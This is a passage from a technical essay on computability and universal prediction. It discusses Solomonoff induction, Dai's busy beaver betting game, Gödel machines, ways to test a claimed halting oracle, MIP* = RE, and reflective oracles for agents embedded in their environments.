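In the guessing game, a right guess scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Over 10,000 rounds, one of the constant players scores at least 5,000. An agent that uses exponential weights therefore has an expected score of at least 4,737 on any sequence, including one that an opponent with an oracle builds against it, whereas M's guesses may all be wrong. An agent that uses all computable strategies is not itself computable, but one that uses a finite list of them is, and the same proof applies.

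The bound fails if one choice can affect all later payoffs. Suppose the agent must choose one of two doors in the first round and can never go back. It receives 1 in every round behind one door and nothing behind the other. Whatever probabilities the agent uses, there is a world in which it picks the good door with probability at most 1/2. Its expected total over 10,000 rounds in that world is at most 5,000, while the strategy that picks the good door earns 10,000. The proof assumed that the agent could follow a different strategy in each round and receive that strategy's payoff, which isn't possible when the agent can't switch doors. Both worlds are computable, so adding uncomputable hypotheses would not help.

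### The busy beaver betting game

Dai then proposed a game without an opponent. The sequence consists of BB(1) 1s followed by a 0, BB(2) 1s followed by a 0, BB(4) 1s followed by a 0, and so on, doubling the number of states each time. In each round the player bets on 0 or 1. A bet on 0 pays 1 if the next bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. A bet on 1 pays 2⁻¹⁰⁰ whatever the next bit is. Dai argued that a person who knows the rule should bet on 1 in every round after the first few, and that an agent using M will do infinitely worse.

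The first part of his argument compares always betting on 1 with always betting on 0. Since BB(1) = 1, BB(2) = 6 and BB(4) = 107, the first three 0s come in rounds 2, 9 and 117, and always betting on 0 earns 3 from them. The next block contains BB(8) 1s, an unknown number vastly larger than 2¹⁰⁰. Always betting on 1 therefore takes the lead after about 3 × 2¹⁰⁰ rounds and never loses it.

Dai's further claim that no other computable strategy is better is not strictly true. A strategy that bets on 0 only in rounds 2, 9 and 117 is better by almost 3, and a longer table of busy beaver values would add a little more. But these gains are always finite. To profit from a block, a strategy has to bet on 0 at the right moment after fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ wrong bets. A program that managed this in every block could use the earlier blocks to narrow the next busy beaver number down to fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ candidates,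 so 100 further bits would identify it. For large n, getting from BB(2ⁿ) to BB(2ⁿ⁺¹) takes far more than 100 bits, because the larger number solves the halting problem for machines with twice as many states.

If an agent uses M, it bets on 0 whenever M gives 0 a probability above 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Dai estimates this probability as 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the length of the shortest program that computes the current position from the earlier blocks. After BB(2ⁿ), for example, the agent would wrongly bet on 0 when the number of 1s reaches 2 · BB(2ⁿ), and again when it reaches another simple function of BB(2ⁿ), such as 3 · BB(2ⁿ)² + 4. It loses 2⁻¹⁰⁰ on each of these bets. The estimate isn't a proof, because program lengths depend on the universal machine and Dai doesn't show that M's probability stays above 2⁻¹⁰⁰ at such points in block after block. If it does stay above 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent's total loss grows without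 limit.

But the loss grows extremely slowly. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ programs shorter than 100 bits, so by Dai's estimate the agent makes fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ wrong bets and loses less than 1 per block. No player in our universe could reach the end of the fourth block. The number of blocks completed after N rounds grows more slowly than any computable function of N that increases without limit. The bound for exponential weights grows like √N, so it allows much larger losses.

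Dai foresaw the objection and suggested a slower sequence, in which the length of each block is the smallest number that no program of 100 bits or fewer can compute from the earlier lengths. His arithmetic is wrong, however, because the programs are self-delimiting. At most 2¹⁰⁰ numbers have a program that short, so no block can contain more than 2¹⁰⁰ 1s. Always betting on 1 then earns at most about 1 per block, and probably far less, since 100 bits are enough to write out most numbers somewhat smaller than 2¹⁰⁰. Always betting on 0 earns exactly 1 per block, so Dai's recommended strategy gains nothing and probably loses. Raising the limit from 100 bits to 200 should make the blocks long enough for the example to work as intended.

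The original game also shows that a good bettor can be a poor forecaster. A player whose probability for 0 stays below 2⁻¹⁰⁰ in every round will always bet on 1, but her log loss is more than 100 bits at each 0, and so more than 400 bits over the first four blocks. M's log loss over those blocks is at most about 81 bits, plus a constant that depends on its universal machine. This is because there are about 2⁸¹ eight-state machines, so about 81 bits can specify the one that runs longest before halting, and a program that contains that machine can compute all four block lengths. If the constant is small, M beats her by a wide margin in the first of the three games, but on Dai's estimate it still loses the betting game.

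### Choosing by proof

The person in Dai's game proves that one strategy earns more than another without working out the probability that the next bit is 0. Dai concluded from such cases that a computable agent can hold beliefs in the form of a precisely defined but uncomputable probability distribution, and may then be able to prove that action A has a higher expected utility than action B, even if it can compute neither value.

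His first example was a bit that is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), where a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100), which is more than 1 because BB(n+1) is always larger than BB(n), so the agent should prefer the bet to a certain payoff of 1. But 1/BB(100) is a single fraction that some program prints, so M already has a hypothesis with this probability. The example becomes uncomputable if the agent gets a new offer in every round, with the offer in round n paying BB(n+1) with probability 1/BB(n). No program can compute these numbers for every n, but the same short proof applies to each offer, so the agent should accept them all. Exponential weights would give no guarantee here, because the payoffs are unbounded.

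Demski suggested calling such beliefs incompletely specified, because the agent's logic can prove only some facts about them. For example, if ZF is sound, an agent that accepts only proofs in ZF can never establish that a guaranteed payoff of 1/2 is better than a bet that pays 1 if the 215-state machine halts. Dai acknowledged that an agent needs another way to choose in such cases. It would have to come from a theory of uncertainty about mathematical facts, which he said he did not have.

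### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Dai later recalled that an existing design used a similar idea. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a machine that can rewrite its own program. The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its environment and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, initial code, utility function and whatever its designers know about the environment. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now will bring higher expected utility than leaving the code as it is. When it finds both, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace the proof searcher as well.

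An agent that leaves its code as it is can still search further and switch later, so the proof must show that switching now is better than waiting for an even better program. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is the best available, given the axioms and the utility function.

A Gödel machine's environment doesn't have to be computable. Schmidhuber points out that the machine may still find a strategy that provably maximises its utility, since proofs can be about uncomputable objects. Suppose the machine plays Dai's betting game for a million rounds, starts by always betting on 0, and has axioms that state the game's rule. After round 117 it can prove that betting on 0 will never pay again during its life, because BB(8) is larger than BB(5), which is far more than a million. Switching to 1 brings a small gain in every remaining round. The proof doesn't require the value of BB(8) or a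 probability for any bit.

A Gödel machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. Schmidhuber accepted that for some environments and utility functions it never finds a suitable proof and keeps its initial program, however bad. He replied that people face the same limits. Dai disagreed in part, because people also act on mathematical claims they consider likely but can't prove, and he wanted machines to look for likely improvements too.

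Dai also doubted that the axioms could express everything we would want. Schmidhuber allows axioms stating, for instance, that the environment follows some computable or limit-computable distribution. Dai wanted to state that the environment probably has a short mathematical description of any kind, but did not know how to formalise that. If the axioms wrongly rule out the true environment, the machine's proofs are still valid, but they describe a different environment.

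### An agent that can question an oracle

Players in the betting and guessing games cannot investigate the world. Suppose the world contains a halting oracle that only Alice can question, and a signal emits the digits of Ω. To learn the first digit, she asks whether a program ever halts if it adds up Ω from below and stops when its total exceeds 1/2. She then asks the same about 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the answer, and so on, with one question per digit. After 1,000 digits, her total log loss is zero, while M's is at least 1,000 − c bits. The log-score bound doesn't apply because Alice's predictions depend on answers that M never receives.

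If M's input includes the oracle's answers, the bound applies again. A program can compute the digits from the answers, so Alice's method is now a computable way of predicting the whole input. M may have to treat each answer as a coin flip, as Alice does before she hears it, but if her method has weight 2⁻²⁰, M's total loss on answers and digits together is at most 20 bits more than hers.

An agent that acts must also decide whether to consult a halting oracle. Suppose that in each round the agent is given a program and says whether it halts. A right answer scores 3/4, and the agent gets another 1/4 if it did not ask the oracle first. Asking the oracle and repeating its answer is a computable strategy, although the oracle is not computable, and it scores 3/4 in every round. Suppose the agent also sees the oracle's answer at the end of each round, so that it can work out what every strategy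 would have scored. If this strategy has initial weight 2⁻²⁰, an agent that uses exponential weights has an expected total score of at least 7,237 over 10,000 rounds, which is the strategy's 7,500 minus a regret of at most 263.

AIXI can also do well here without a hypothesis that contains an oracle. Its mixture includes a computable environment that flips a coin for each answer and then rewards the agent for repeating it. This environment correctly predicts that repeating the answers will be rewarded, so AIXI can learn to rely on the device if it asks often enough to collect the evidence. This doesn't settle whether AIXI could also come to believe that the device is an oracle.

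The difference matters when the agent wants to use the answers for something new. Suppose it may press a button once, and the result is very good if a certain program never halts and disastrous if it does. Someone who believes the device is a halting oracle will ask about the program and act on the answer. The hypothesis with the coin flips links the answers only to the earlier rewards, so an agent relying on it has no reason to expect the answers to be relevant to the button. In a long series of predictions, M could learn the new link with a loss of at most 20 bits, but the agent has only one chance.

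*Complexity and Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) considers a light in the sky that flashes the correct answers to halting questions. Yudkowsky argues that a mind could not tell from looking at the light that the answers are true, and would have to be built to trust it. An agent that receives a reward for each right answer does not need this trust, because it can learn from the rewards which answers to repeat, but it has no such rewards before it presses the button.

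## Could a computable agent come to believe that its world contains something uncomputable?

An agent can learn to repeat a halting oracle's answers without any hypothesis that the device is an oracle. Dai's *is induction unformalizable?* (2005) describes a case in which this seems not to be enough. Visitors from an advanced civilisation tell us that some laws of physics are uncomputable and offer to sell sealed boxes that answer one halting question an hour. Scientists test a free sample in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong with it. Many people want to buy, but an artificial intelligence that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids the sale. It uses the universal prior, which gives halting oracles probability zero, so it concludes that the sample has been right by luck.

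Dai thought that such evidence would eventually convince people, and that the universal prior therefore fails to capture what we mean by learning from experience.

### How lucky would the box seem?

M gives probability zero to the box being right about every program, because the full list of answers is uncomputable and M gives positive probability only to infinite sequences that some program prints. But M gives a long finite run of right answers far more probability than coin flips would. Suppose the scientists ask about the first 2²⁰ programs in order, which takes about 120 years. A computable impostor could pick a number k at random between 0 and 2²⁰, run all the programs side by side until k of them have halted, and then answer "halts" for those and "never halts" for the rest. If k is the number of programs that halt, every answer is right. The chance is about one in a million, while coin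 flips would succeed with probability 2 to the power of roughly minus one million. Jānis Bārzdiņš used this trick in 1968 to show that such lists of answers are highly compressible.

If the impostor has weight 2⁻²⁰ in M, dominance limits M's total log loss to about 40 bits. M therefore gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 or less on at most 40 of more than a million questions. An agent using M would confidently expect the next answer to be right, while remaining certain that the box will eventually fail.

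M's ability to predict the box's answers depends on the questions, since answers that reveal the digits of Ω would be as unpredictable for M as the digits are. It also depends on M being uncomputable. A computable agent can't wait for all the programs that halt, so it usually can't predict the box's answers to hard questions and has to judge the box by the answers it can check.

### Stronger machines and Tarski's theorem

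An obvious fix is to build the prior from machines with a halting oracle. The new prior gives the visitors' box positive probability, but Dai pointed out that it gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for those machines. The same problem recurs at each further step up the arithmetical hierarchy.

Dai had earlier proposed skipping the hierarchy and measuring complexity by the length of descriptions in the language of set theory. A description of l symbols from an alphabet of n symbols would contribute n⁻ˡ to the probability of the object it describes. For the total to stay finite, no description may be the beginning of another. This prior gives positive probability to halting oracles and the oracles for every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, because set theory can define them. But it gives probability zero to a device that decides whether any given statement of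 set theory is true.

The reason is Alfred Tarski's theorem that a language of this strength cannot define truth for its own sentences. We can number all formulas that have one blank for a number. If set theory had a formula that held of exactly its true sentences, we could use it to write another formula with one blank: "formula number n, with n in its blank, is not true". This formula would have a number, d, and putting d in its blank would give a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. So the truth formula can't exist. A finite description of the device's answers would supply one, so no such description exists either. We could add a word for "true in set theory" to the language, but the extended language could not define its own truths.

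In the 2009 discussion, Dai suggested stopping at a language that contains all the truths that computable minds can prove. Demski replied that this language would contain every truth that anyone can state, because every true sentence is an axiom of some computable logic. The difficulty is knowing which axioms are true.

### The Berry argument

Dai's other argument needs no oracle. It adapts Berry's paradox, in which the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters" defines a number in under sixty letters. For any prior P over finite strings, let x be the first string whose probability under P is below some extremely small number with a short name. This description of x is short, so a prior that favours objects with short descriptions should give x far more probability than P does.

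Demski objected that description length need not be the only thing that determines probability. Dai answered with a version that uses only dominance. His construction involves enormous numbers, but powers of four are enough. For each n, let xₙ be the first string with P(x) < 4⁻ⁿ. There must be one, because at most 4ⁿ strings can have a probability of 4⁻ⁿ or more. Now define

P′(x) = ½ · P(x) + ½ · Σ 2⁻ⁿ,

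where the sum runs over every n for which x = xₙ. The probabilities P′(x) add up to 1. But P′(xₙ) is at least 2⁻⁽ⁿ⁺¹⁾, which is more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ times P(xₙ). Since this factor grows without limit, P does not dominate P′. P′ does dominate P, because it always gives at least half as much probability.

If a language can define P, then P′ is definable in a language one level higher, which can also express truth in the first language. Demski suspected that the paradox depends on referring to all levels at once, which would make x ill-defined. Dai replied that any particular P requires only one further level.

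A defender of the universal prior can reply that a short description should raise a string's probability only if the description is a program. For this prior, xₙ is roughly the first string that no program shorter than 2n bits prints, and a phrase that picks it out does not help anyone print it. This reply assumes that no physical process could find xₙ and show it to us, which is the point in dispute. But the Berry argument applies to every definable prior, so we need some other ground for choosing among them.

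### Schmidhuber's generalised priors

One possible requirement is that a program should at least be able to approximate the prior in the limit. The universal prior meets this requirement, but so does a more inclusive prior. The universal prior is based on monotone machines, which can never erase what they have printed. Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also considers machines that may revise their output, provided each revision moves it later in alphabetical order, with 0 before 1.

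Such a machine can produce the complete list of halting answers. It starts with a 0, for "never halts", beside every program, runs all the programs side by side, and changes a 0 to a 1 whenever one halts. Each answer changes at most once, but there is no general way to tell when an answer is final. A prior based on coin flips fed to a universal machine of this kind gives probability at least 2⁻ᴸ to the visitors' box being right forever, where L is the length in bits of the program that produces the list. The same prior gives positive probability to a signal that emits Ω. Schmidhuber proves that this prior dominates M and that a program can approximate it in the limit, as the difference of two numbers approached from below. *The New AI*, a later summary of this work, recommends it over Solomonoff's prior to anyone interested in limit-computable priors.

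The new prior also misses some patterns. Machines that can revise their output in either direction, as long as every bit eventually settles, can briefly describe strings that have no short description on the more restricted machines. But a universal prior built from these freer machines is not limit-computable, because some of their programs never settle and no program can determine which, even in the limit.

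There is also no best limit-computable prior. Schmidhuber's article includes a proof by Hutter, which resembles the Berry argument. The proof takes any limit-computable prior P that gives every whole number a positive probability, and divides the numbers into blocks, with 2n numbers in the nth block. In each block, it picks a number whose probability under P is at most twice the smallest in the block. A new prior Q gives that number n times its probability under P and gives the block's other numbers zero. Q gives the whole block no more probability than P does, because 2n times the smallest probability can't exceed the block's total. But n grows without limit from block to block, so P does not dominate Q. The factor of two keeps ties from causing endless switching between numbers. A program that approximates Q can keep its current choice until another number's estimated probability is less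 than half as large, so it changes its choice only finitely often in each block.

Schmidhuber himself doubted that observers could use the richer priors. If the apparent noise in our universe came from one of his output-revising machines, we might never detect the pattern, because no computable amount of time would be enough to expose it. He found the opposite extreme, his speed prior, more plausible. It gives less probability to whatever takes longer to compute, and it rules out halting oracles altogether.

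### Methods of prediction and possible worlds

Yudkowsky's 2009 reply to Dai implies that people who look for a richer prior misread the hypotheses in M. He treats these hypotheses as methods of prediction, so they need not describe every world that could exist. Suppose Alice, who is computable, becomes convinced that the box is a halting oracle. M already includes her predictions about the box, so its predictions can't be much worse than hers.

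Demski accepted that a computable agent could not outpredict M by approximating a richer prior. But he thought such a prior might have other advantages, such as letting the agent explicitly recognise a halting oracle in its environment when there is enough evidence for one.

Predicting as if the box were an oracle is different from believing that it is one. An agent that uses M and does not discount the future will buy a contract that costs 0.99 and pays 1 if the box ever gives a wrong answer or breaks down, because M assigns probability 1 to the box failing one day. Alice, who is 90% sure that it never will, values the contract at no more than 0.1. If she is right about the box, the other agent has wasted its money, although no observation will ever prove this. With discounting, the disagreement almost disappears, since M also assigns high probability to the box working for a long time.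 The disagreement matters mainly to agents that care about the unlimited future or about facts they will never observe.

A computable agent can represent Alice's belief as the sentence "For every program, the box answers 'halts' if and only if the program halts." The sentence is finite, and the agent can give it a probability without being able to compute everything it implies. For example, suppose an agent gives the sentence a probability of 1/1,000 and otherwise assumes that the box flips coins. The agent then asks 20 questions whose answers it has already proved. Each right answer doubles the odds in favour of the sentence, so if all 20 are right, the odds rise to about 1,050 to 1. A computable agent can therefore come to believe that the box is a halting oracle. Whether it should believe this depends on how well its tests rule out boxes that answer better than a coin but are not halting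 oracles.

In *RE*, a reply to Dai's story, Goertzel (2005) argued that a finite mind can have no evidence that separates "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with my resources", and should therefore give the two claims the same probability. He seems right about the evidence, but the conclusion does not follow. The box might contain an ordinary computer much larger than any of ours, whose answers could be computable but beyond our resources. Giving both claims the same probability would mean giving this explanation probability zero, although it is the most natural alternative to the visitors' story.

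### Testing the box

Martin Davis, one of the founders of computability theory, asked in 1958 how we could rule out that extraterrestrial visitors might one day give us a device that computes an uncomputable function. Leitsch, Schachner and Svozil (2007), in *How to acknowledge hypercomputation?*, take up his question and treat the device as a black box, known only by its answers.

If the box correctly says that a program halts, we can confirm this by running the program, though it may take as many steps as a busy beaver number. If the box says that a program never halts, running the program can refute the answer but not confirm it. We would need a proof to confirm it, and for any sound theory whose axioms a program can list, there are programs that never halt but that the theory cannot prove never halt.

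The scientists can ask questions whose answers they already know. If an impostor merely runs each program for a trillion steps, they can catch it with a program that counts to a trillion and one and then halts. An impostor is harder to catch if it searches all ZF proofs up to a certain length for a proof that the program halts, and answers "never halts" if it finds none. A tester who knows the length limit can write a program that searches the same proofs for a proof that the program itself halts, then loops forever if it finds one and halts otherwise. If ZF is sound, the program finds no such proof, so it halts, and the impostor wrongly answers "never halts". But an impostor with a higher limit would pass this test. More generally, the tester can grade only the answers she can establish, and a computable impostor with the same axioms and more time can establish them too.

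Every finite set of right answers also fits some computable table. A century of hourly questions produces about 877,000 answers, which take up roughly 110 kilobytes. Leitsch and colleagues therefore conclude that finite tests can refute the claim that a box is an oracle but can't verify it. They suggest timing the box's answers. If it answers just as fast when the known proofs are long and difficult, it is at least not behaving like an ordinary proof searcher. Such speed would be evidence against a fake that starts computing when it receives the question, but not against one that had its answers stored in advance.

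### Checking answers by asking more questions

Sometimes we can check an answer without knowing it in advance. In 1989, Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced program checking, which tests a program's answer to one question by asking it related questions. Suppose a box reports whether two networks of points and lines are equivalent, meaning that relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. If it answers yes, we can ask for the relabelling and verify it. If it answers no, we secretly pick one of the two networks at random, shuffle its labels, and ask the box which one it came from. When the networks really differ, a sufficiently powerful box can always answer correctly. When they are equivalent, the shuffled network contains no clue, so the box has to guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

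This is an example of an interactive proof, in which a verifier with limited time questions a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier's time can grow no faster than a fixed power of the length of the claim it is checking. Adi Shamir proved that one prover can convince such a verifier of exactly the claims that a computer could settle with similarly limited memory and unlimited time. Running a program with even 300 bits of memory to see whether it halts can take far too long, but if the program never halts, a prover could convince us of that in a short conversation.

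No test of this kind can work for all programs. Suppose one did. It would always finish, accept a true claim that a program never halts with probability at least 2/3 when questioning a genuine oracle, and accept a false claim with probability at most 1/3 whatever the box answered. Because the box answers only yes or no, a test that always finishes has only finitely many possible runs. We could therefore write a program that considers every possible way of answering and computes the highest probability of acceptance. That probability would be at least 2/3 if the claim were true and at most 1/3 if it were false, so the program would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The same argument applies to a test of the claim that a program halts.

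Two provers who cannot communicate can prove more to a verifier than a single prover can, because the verifier can compare their answers. *MIP∗ = RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the provers claim that the points of a network can be split into two groups so that at least 90% of the lines run between the groups. The verifier picks a random line, chooses one of its ends at random for each prover, and asks which group that end belongs to. The answers must agree if both provers got the same end, and differ otherwise. If the claim is true, the provers can pass with probability at least 0.95. If no split puts more than 60% of the lines between the groups, they pass with probability at most 0.9, and repeating the test widens the gap. The verifier receives only two bits in each round. With two provers, a fast verifier can check claims whose written proofs would be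 exponentially long, but a program could still decide all of these claims given enough time.

### How two entangled provers can show that a program halts

If the provers share entangled quantum particles, their measurements can be correlated in ways that no plan made in advance could reproduce, even though the provers can't use them to send each other messages. In the simplest example, each prover receives a random bit and answers with a bit. They win if their answers differ when both received a 1, and agree otherwise. They can win at most 75% of the time without entanglement, but about 85% of the time with it.

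Ji and colleagues show how to quickly turn any program into a game of this kind, with one round of questions and an ordinary computer as the verifier. If the program halts, entangled provers have a strategy that always wins. If it never halts, no strategy wins with probability above 1/2, so the chance of winning 20 games in a row is less than one in a million. Twenty straight wins are therefore strong evidence that the program halts. The result is known as MIP∗ = RE. MIP∗ is the class of problems that such provers can help to verify, and RE is the class of problems, such as halting, whose "yes" answers a program can confirm. *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (2025) proves a version for a more restricted type of game, with the same winning probabilities in the two cases.

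An algorithm can't try every strategy here, because the provers may share any amount of entanglement. But it can search larger and larger quantum systems with increasing precision, which approximates the best chance of winning from below. The best chance is therefore lower semicomputable, but it is not estimable, because an estimate within 1/5 would let us decide whether the program halts.

The proof starts with a series of easy games, in which the provers can always win the nth game if the program halts within n steps. The central step is a compression procedure that turns any suitable series of games into a new one, whose nth game has the same outcome as game 2ⁿ of the old series. The verifier has much less to do in the new game, partly because the provers generate the questions themselves and the game tests whether they did so honestly. After one compression, the nth game covers 2ⁿ steps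 of the program. Ji and colleagues then construct a series that is its own compression, so each of its games covers a run of any length. Compression also raises the amount of entanglement the provers need, and if the program never halts, no finite amount is enough.

### What the provers' success does not verify

Winning the game is evidence that a particular program halts, but not that the provers have a halting oracle. Honest provers could run the program until it stops and then prepare their particles, although the entanglement they need grows with the program's running time. The game also cannot confirm the box's other answer, that a program never halts, because provers may lose if they lack the right strategy or enough entanglement. *The Connes Embedding Problem* (2021) therefore goes too far in describing the provers as able to convince a verifier "whether or not" a given machine halts.

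The verifier also has to trust that the provers are not communicating and that their entanglement is of the right kind. In the usual model, each prover measures a separate quantum system. In the more general commuting-operator model, both measure a single shared system, and the only requirement is that the order of their measurements makes no difference. The two models agree for finite systems, but MIP∗ = RE implies that they differ in general. For some programs that never halt, provers in the commuting-operator model could win Ji and colleagues' game every time. Otherwise, a known method that approximates their best chance of winning from above would eventually identify every program that never halts, which no algorithm can do.

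Lin (2025), in *MIPco = coRE*, proves that provers in the more general model can show that a program never halts, rather than that it halts. For each program there is a game that these provers can win with probability 1, or arbitrarily close to it, if the program never halts, but always win with probability below 1/2 if it halts. A verifier could therefore check the box's "never halts" answers if nature supplied such provers. Provers limited to the usual kind of entanglement also win with probability below 1/2 when the program halts, because the general model includes everything they can do. But for some programs that never halt, they can't win with probability above 1/2 either. Otherwise, a program could list all the programs that never halt by searching for strategies that win with probability above 1/2.

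An experiment could in principle show which model is right, because Ji and colleagues describe a game that only the more general kind of prover can win with probability 1/2 or more. Lin notes that the game's sets of questions and answers have a size of about 10²⁰, far too large for a laboratory. Lin also proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a given game would distinguish the two models.

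## How can an uncomputable agent belong to the environments it reasons about?

AIXI considers only lower semicomputable environments, and a world that contains a second AIXI is generally not one of them. Suppose two copies of AIXI play a repeated game, break ties by a fixed rule, and see each other's moves. To the first copy, the second is part of the environment. If some lower semicomputable environment always gave the second copy's next move probability 1, a program could compute that move by approximating the probabilities from below until one exceeded 1/2. But no program can compute AIXI's moves, so none of AIXI's hypotheses describes its copy correctly in every situation.

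AIXI may still predict its copy well in a particular game. If the copy settles on one move and repeats it forever, for example, a short program describes everything the first agent sees. But dominance does not guarantee good predictions in general, because the true environment has no weight in the mixture. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not think the game is simulating him. Real agents, however, are part of the world they act in, and they often share it with other agents that are about as capable.

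### Why a halting oracle does not help

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If each player is a program that simulates the other before choosing, neither simulation ever ends. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that giving both players a halting oracle doesn't solve the problem, because neither could in general predict a machine with the same oracle.

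*Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains that universal predictors have the same difficulty. An oracle with fixed answers can make a universal predictor's forecasts computable, but it also admits new hypotheses, and a universal predictor for this larger class is not computable even with the oracle. The same problem recurs with each stronger oracle of this kind.

Matching pennies also shows that more computing power could never be enough. If both players made fixed choices and predicted each other correctly, the first would match the second and the second would differ from the first, which is impossible. Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise, and a reflective oracle does the same for machines.

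### The definition of a reflective oracle

Consider machines that can flip coins and consult an oracle O. A query is a pair (T, p), where T is such a machine and p is a fraction between 0 and 1. It asks whether T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, given that T may itself consult O. Suppose first that T is certain to finish and output 0 or 1. The oracle is reflective if it follows three rules for every such query:

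- If T outputs 1 with probability greater than p, O answers 1.
- If T outputs 1 with probability less than p, O answers 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, O may answer at random, with any probability of answering 1.

The random answers are independent of each other, even when two machines make the same query.

Let T be a machine that queries O about (T, 1/2) and outputs the opposite of the answer. T can query O about itself because a standard theorem allows a program to contain its own description. Let x be the probability that O answers 1, so that T outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If 1 − x were greater than 1/2, O would have to answer 1, which would make x equal to 1 and 1 − x equal to 0, a contradiction. If 1 − x were less than 1/2, O would have to answer 0, which would make 1 − x equal to 1, also a contradiction. So x must be 1/2, and T outputs 1 half the time. If T used the threshold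 0.7 instead, the same reasoning would give x = 0.3.

Some machines have several consistent values. If T outputs the oracle's answer to (T, 1/2), then x can be 0, 1/2 or 1. Different reflective oracles can therefore give different answers about what the same machine does.

When a machine T may run forever, the oracle O in effect divides the probability that T never finishes between the outputs 1 and 0, so that their probabilities add up to 1. It then uses the resulting number q as the probability of a 1. If T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never finishes, q can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. O must answer 1 when p is below q and 0 when p is above q. A machine can therefore estimate q to any precision by querying O about p = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on.

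If T never halts, q can be any number from 0 to 1, so a reflective oracle's answers need not reveal whether a machine halts. But no program can estimate the answer probabilities of a reflective oracle. The proof uses the sets A and B from the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Let Tₙ be the machine that runs program n on input n, then outputs 1 if the result is 0, and 0 if it is anything else. The oracle must answer the query (Tₙ, 1/2) with 1 if n is in A and with 0 if n is in B. A program that could estimate the oracle's answer probabilities could therefore separate A from B, which is impossible.

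### Why such oracles exist

The existence proof uses Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to functions that map each point to a set of points. Here, each point is a guess that gives, for each query, the probability that the answer is 1 and, for each machine, the probability that the output is 1.

A rule turns each guess into a set of revised guesses. If T's guessed probability of outputting 1 is above p, the revised answer to (T, p) must be 1. If it is below p, the revised answer must be 0, and if it equals p, the revised answer may be 1 with any probability. To revise a machine's output probability, we carry out one step of its program. For example, if the step is a fair coin flip, the revised probability is the average of the guessed values for the two states that may follow. If the step is an oracle query, we weight those values by the guessed probabilities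 of the oracle's answers.

A guess that appears among its own revisions defines a reflective oracle. Induction on the number of steps shows that its values match what the machines would actually do. Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions guarantees that such a guess exists, because each set of revisions is non-empty, closed and convex, and a limit of revisions is always a revision of the limit. The freedom in the borderline case is necessary because without it the required answer would jump from 0 to 1, leaving no consistent value for the machine that contradicts the oracle.

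### Nash equilibria from oracle answers

An agent can use a reflective oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1, whose expected utilities u₀ and u₁ lie between 0 and 1. Let E be a machine that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2, which is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent queries the oracle about (E, 1/2) and takes the action that the oracle returns. If the actions are equally good, the oracle may return either one, and both are optimal. Exact ties, which make AIXI harder to compute, are therefore not a problem for this agent.

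Suppose both players in matching pennies choose this way. Winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. Action 1 is heads, and s₁ and s₂ are the players' probabilities of choosing heads. For the first player, heads has expected utility s₂ and tails has expected utility 1 − s₂, so E outputs 1 with probability s₂. For the second player, E outputs 1 with probability 1 − s₁.

If s₂ were above 1/2, the first player would always choose heads. The second player would then always choose tails, so s₂ would be 0. If s₂ were below 1/2, the first player would always choose tails and the second always heads, so s₂ would be 1. Both cases are contradictory, so s₂ must be 1/2. The second player can randomise only if 1 − s₁ = 1/2, so both players choose heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium. All the randomness comes from the oracle, and its answers to the two players must be independent.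 If both players always received the same random answer, the first player would win every round.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of such players. The players' choices form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle answers their queries correctly, and every equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. Each player treats the others as ordinary parts of its environment, so the theory doesn't have to specify separately who counts as a player.

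Conversely, given n queries about machines that each query the oracle at most B times, and only about one another, one can construct a game with n(2B + 1) players whose equilibria give correct answers to all n queries. The game for the machine that contradicts the oracle has three players.

### Approximating a reflective oracle

The fixed-point theorem doesn't give a method for finding a reflective oracle, but Wyeth and colleagues, extending an earlier proof by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, show that a program can approximate one in the limit. The program lists all queries and, at stage k, looks for answer probabilities for the first k of them, rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. It runs the machines in those queries for k steps and checks whether their behavior so far contradicts the proposed answers. If not, it tries to extend the proposal to stage k + 1, where each earlier probability may change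 by at most 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and tries another proposal.

By the fixed-point theorem, some reflective oracle exists, and rounding its answers gives proposals that pass the check at every stage, so the search never runs out of proposals. Since each stage has only finitely many proposals, the program returns to each stage only finitely often. The proposals therefore eventually settle, and their limit is a reflective oracle.

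This search explores a tree whose finite partial branches can be checked by a program, so Jockusch and Soare's theorem about such trees implies that some limit-computable reflective oracle would not let a machine solve the halting problem. Other reflective oracles are far more powerful. Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, because any value of q is allowed for a machine that never halts. For example, let Sₙ be a machine that contains the number n and loops forever. One reflective oracle has q = 1 for Sₙ if program n halts and q = 0 if it doesn't, so a machine with this oracle can solve the halting problem.

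### A predictor that belongs to its own class

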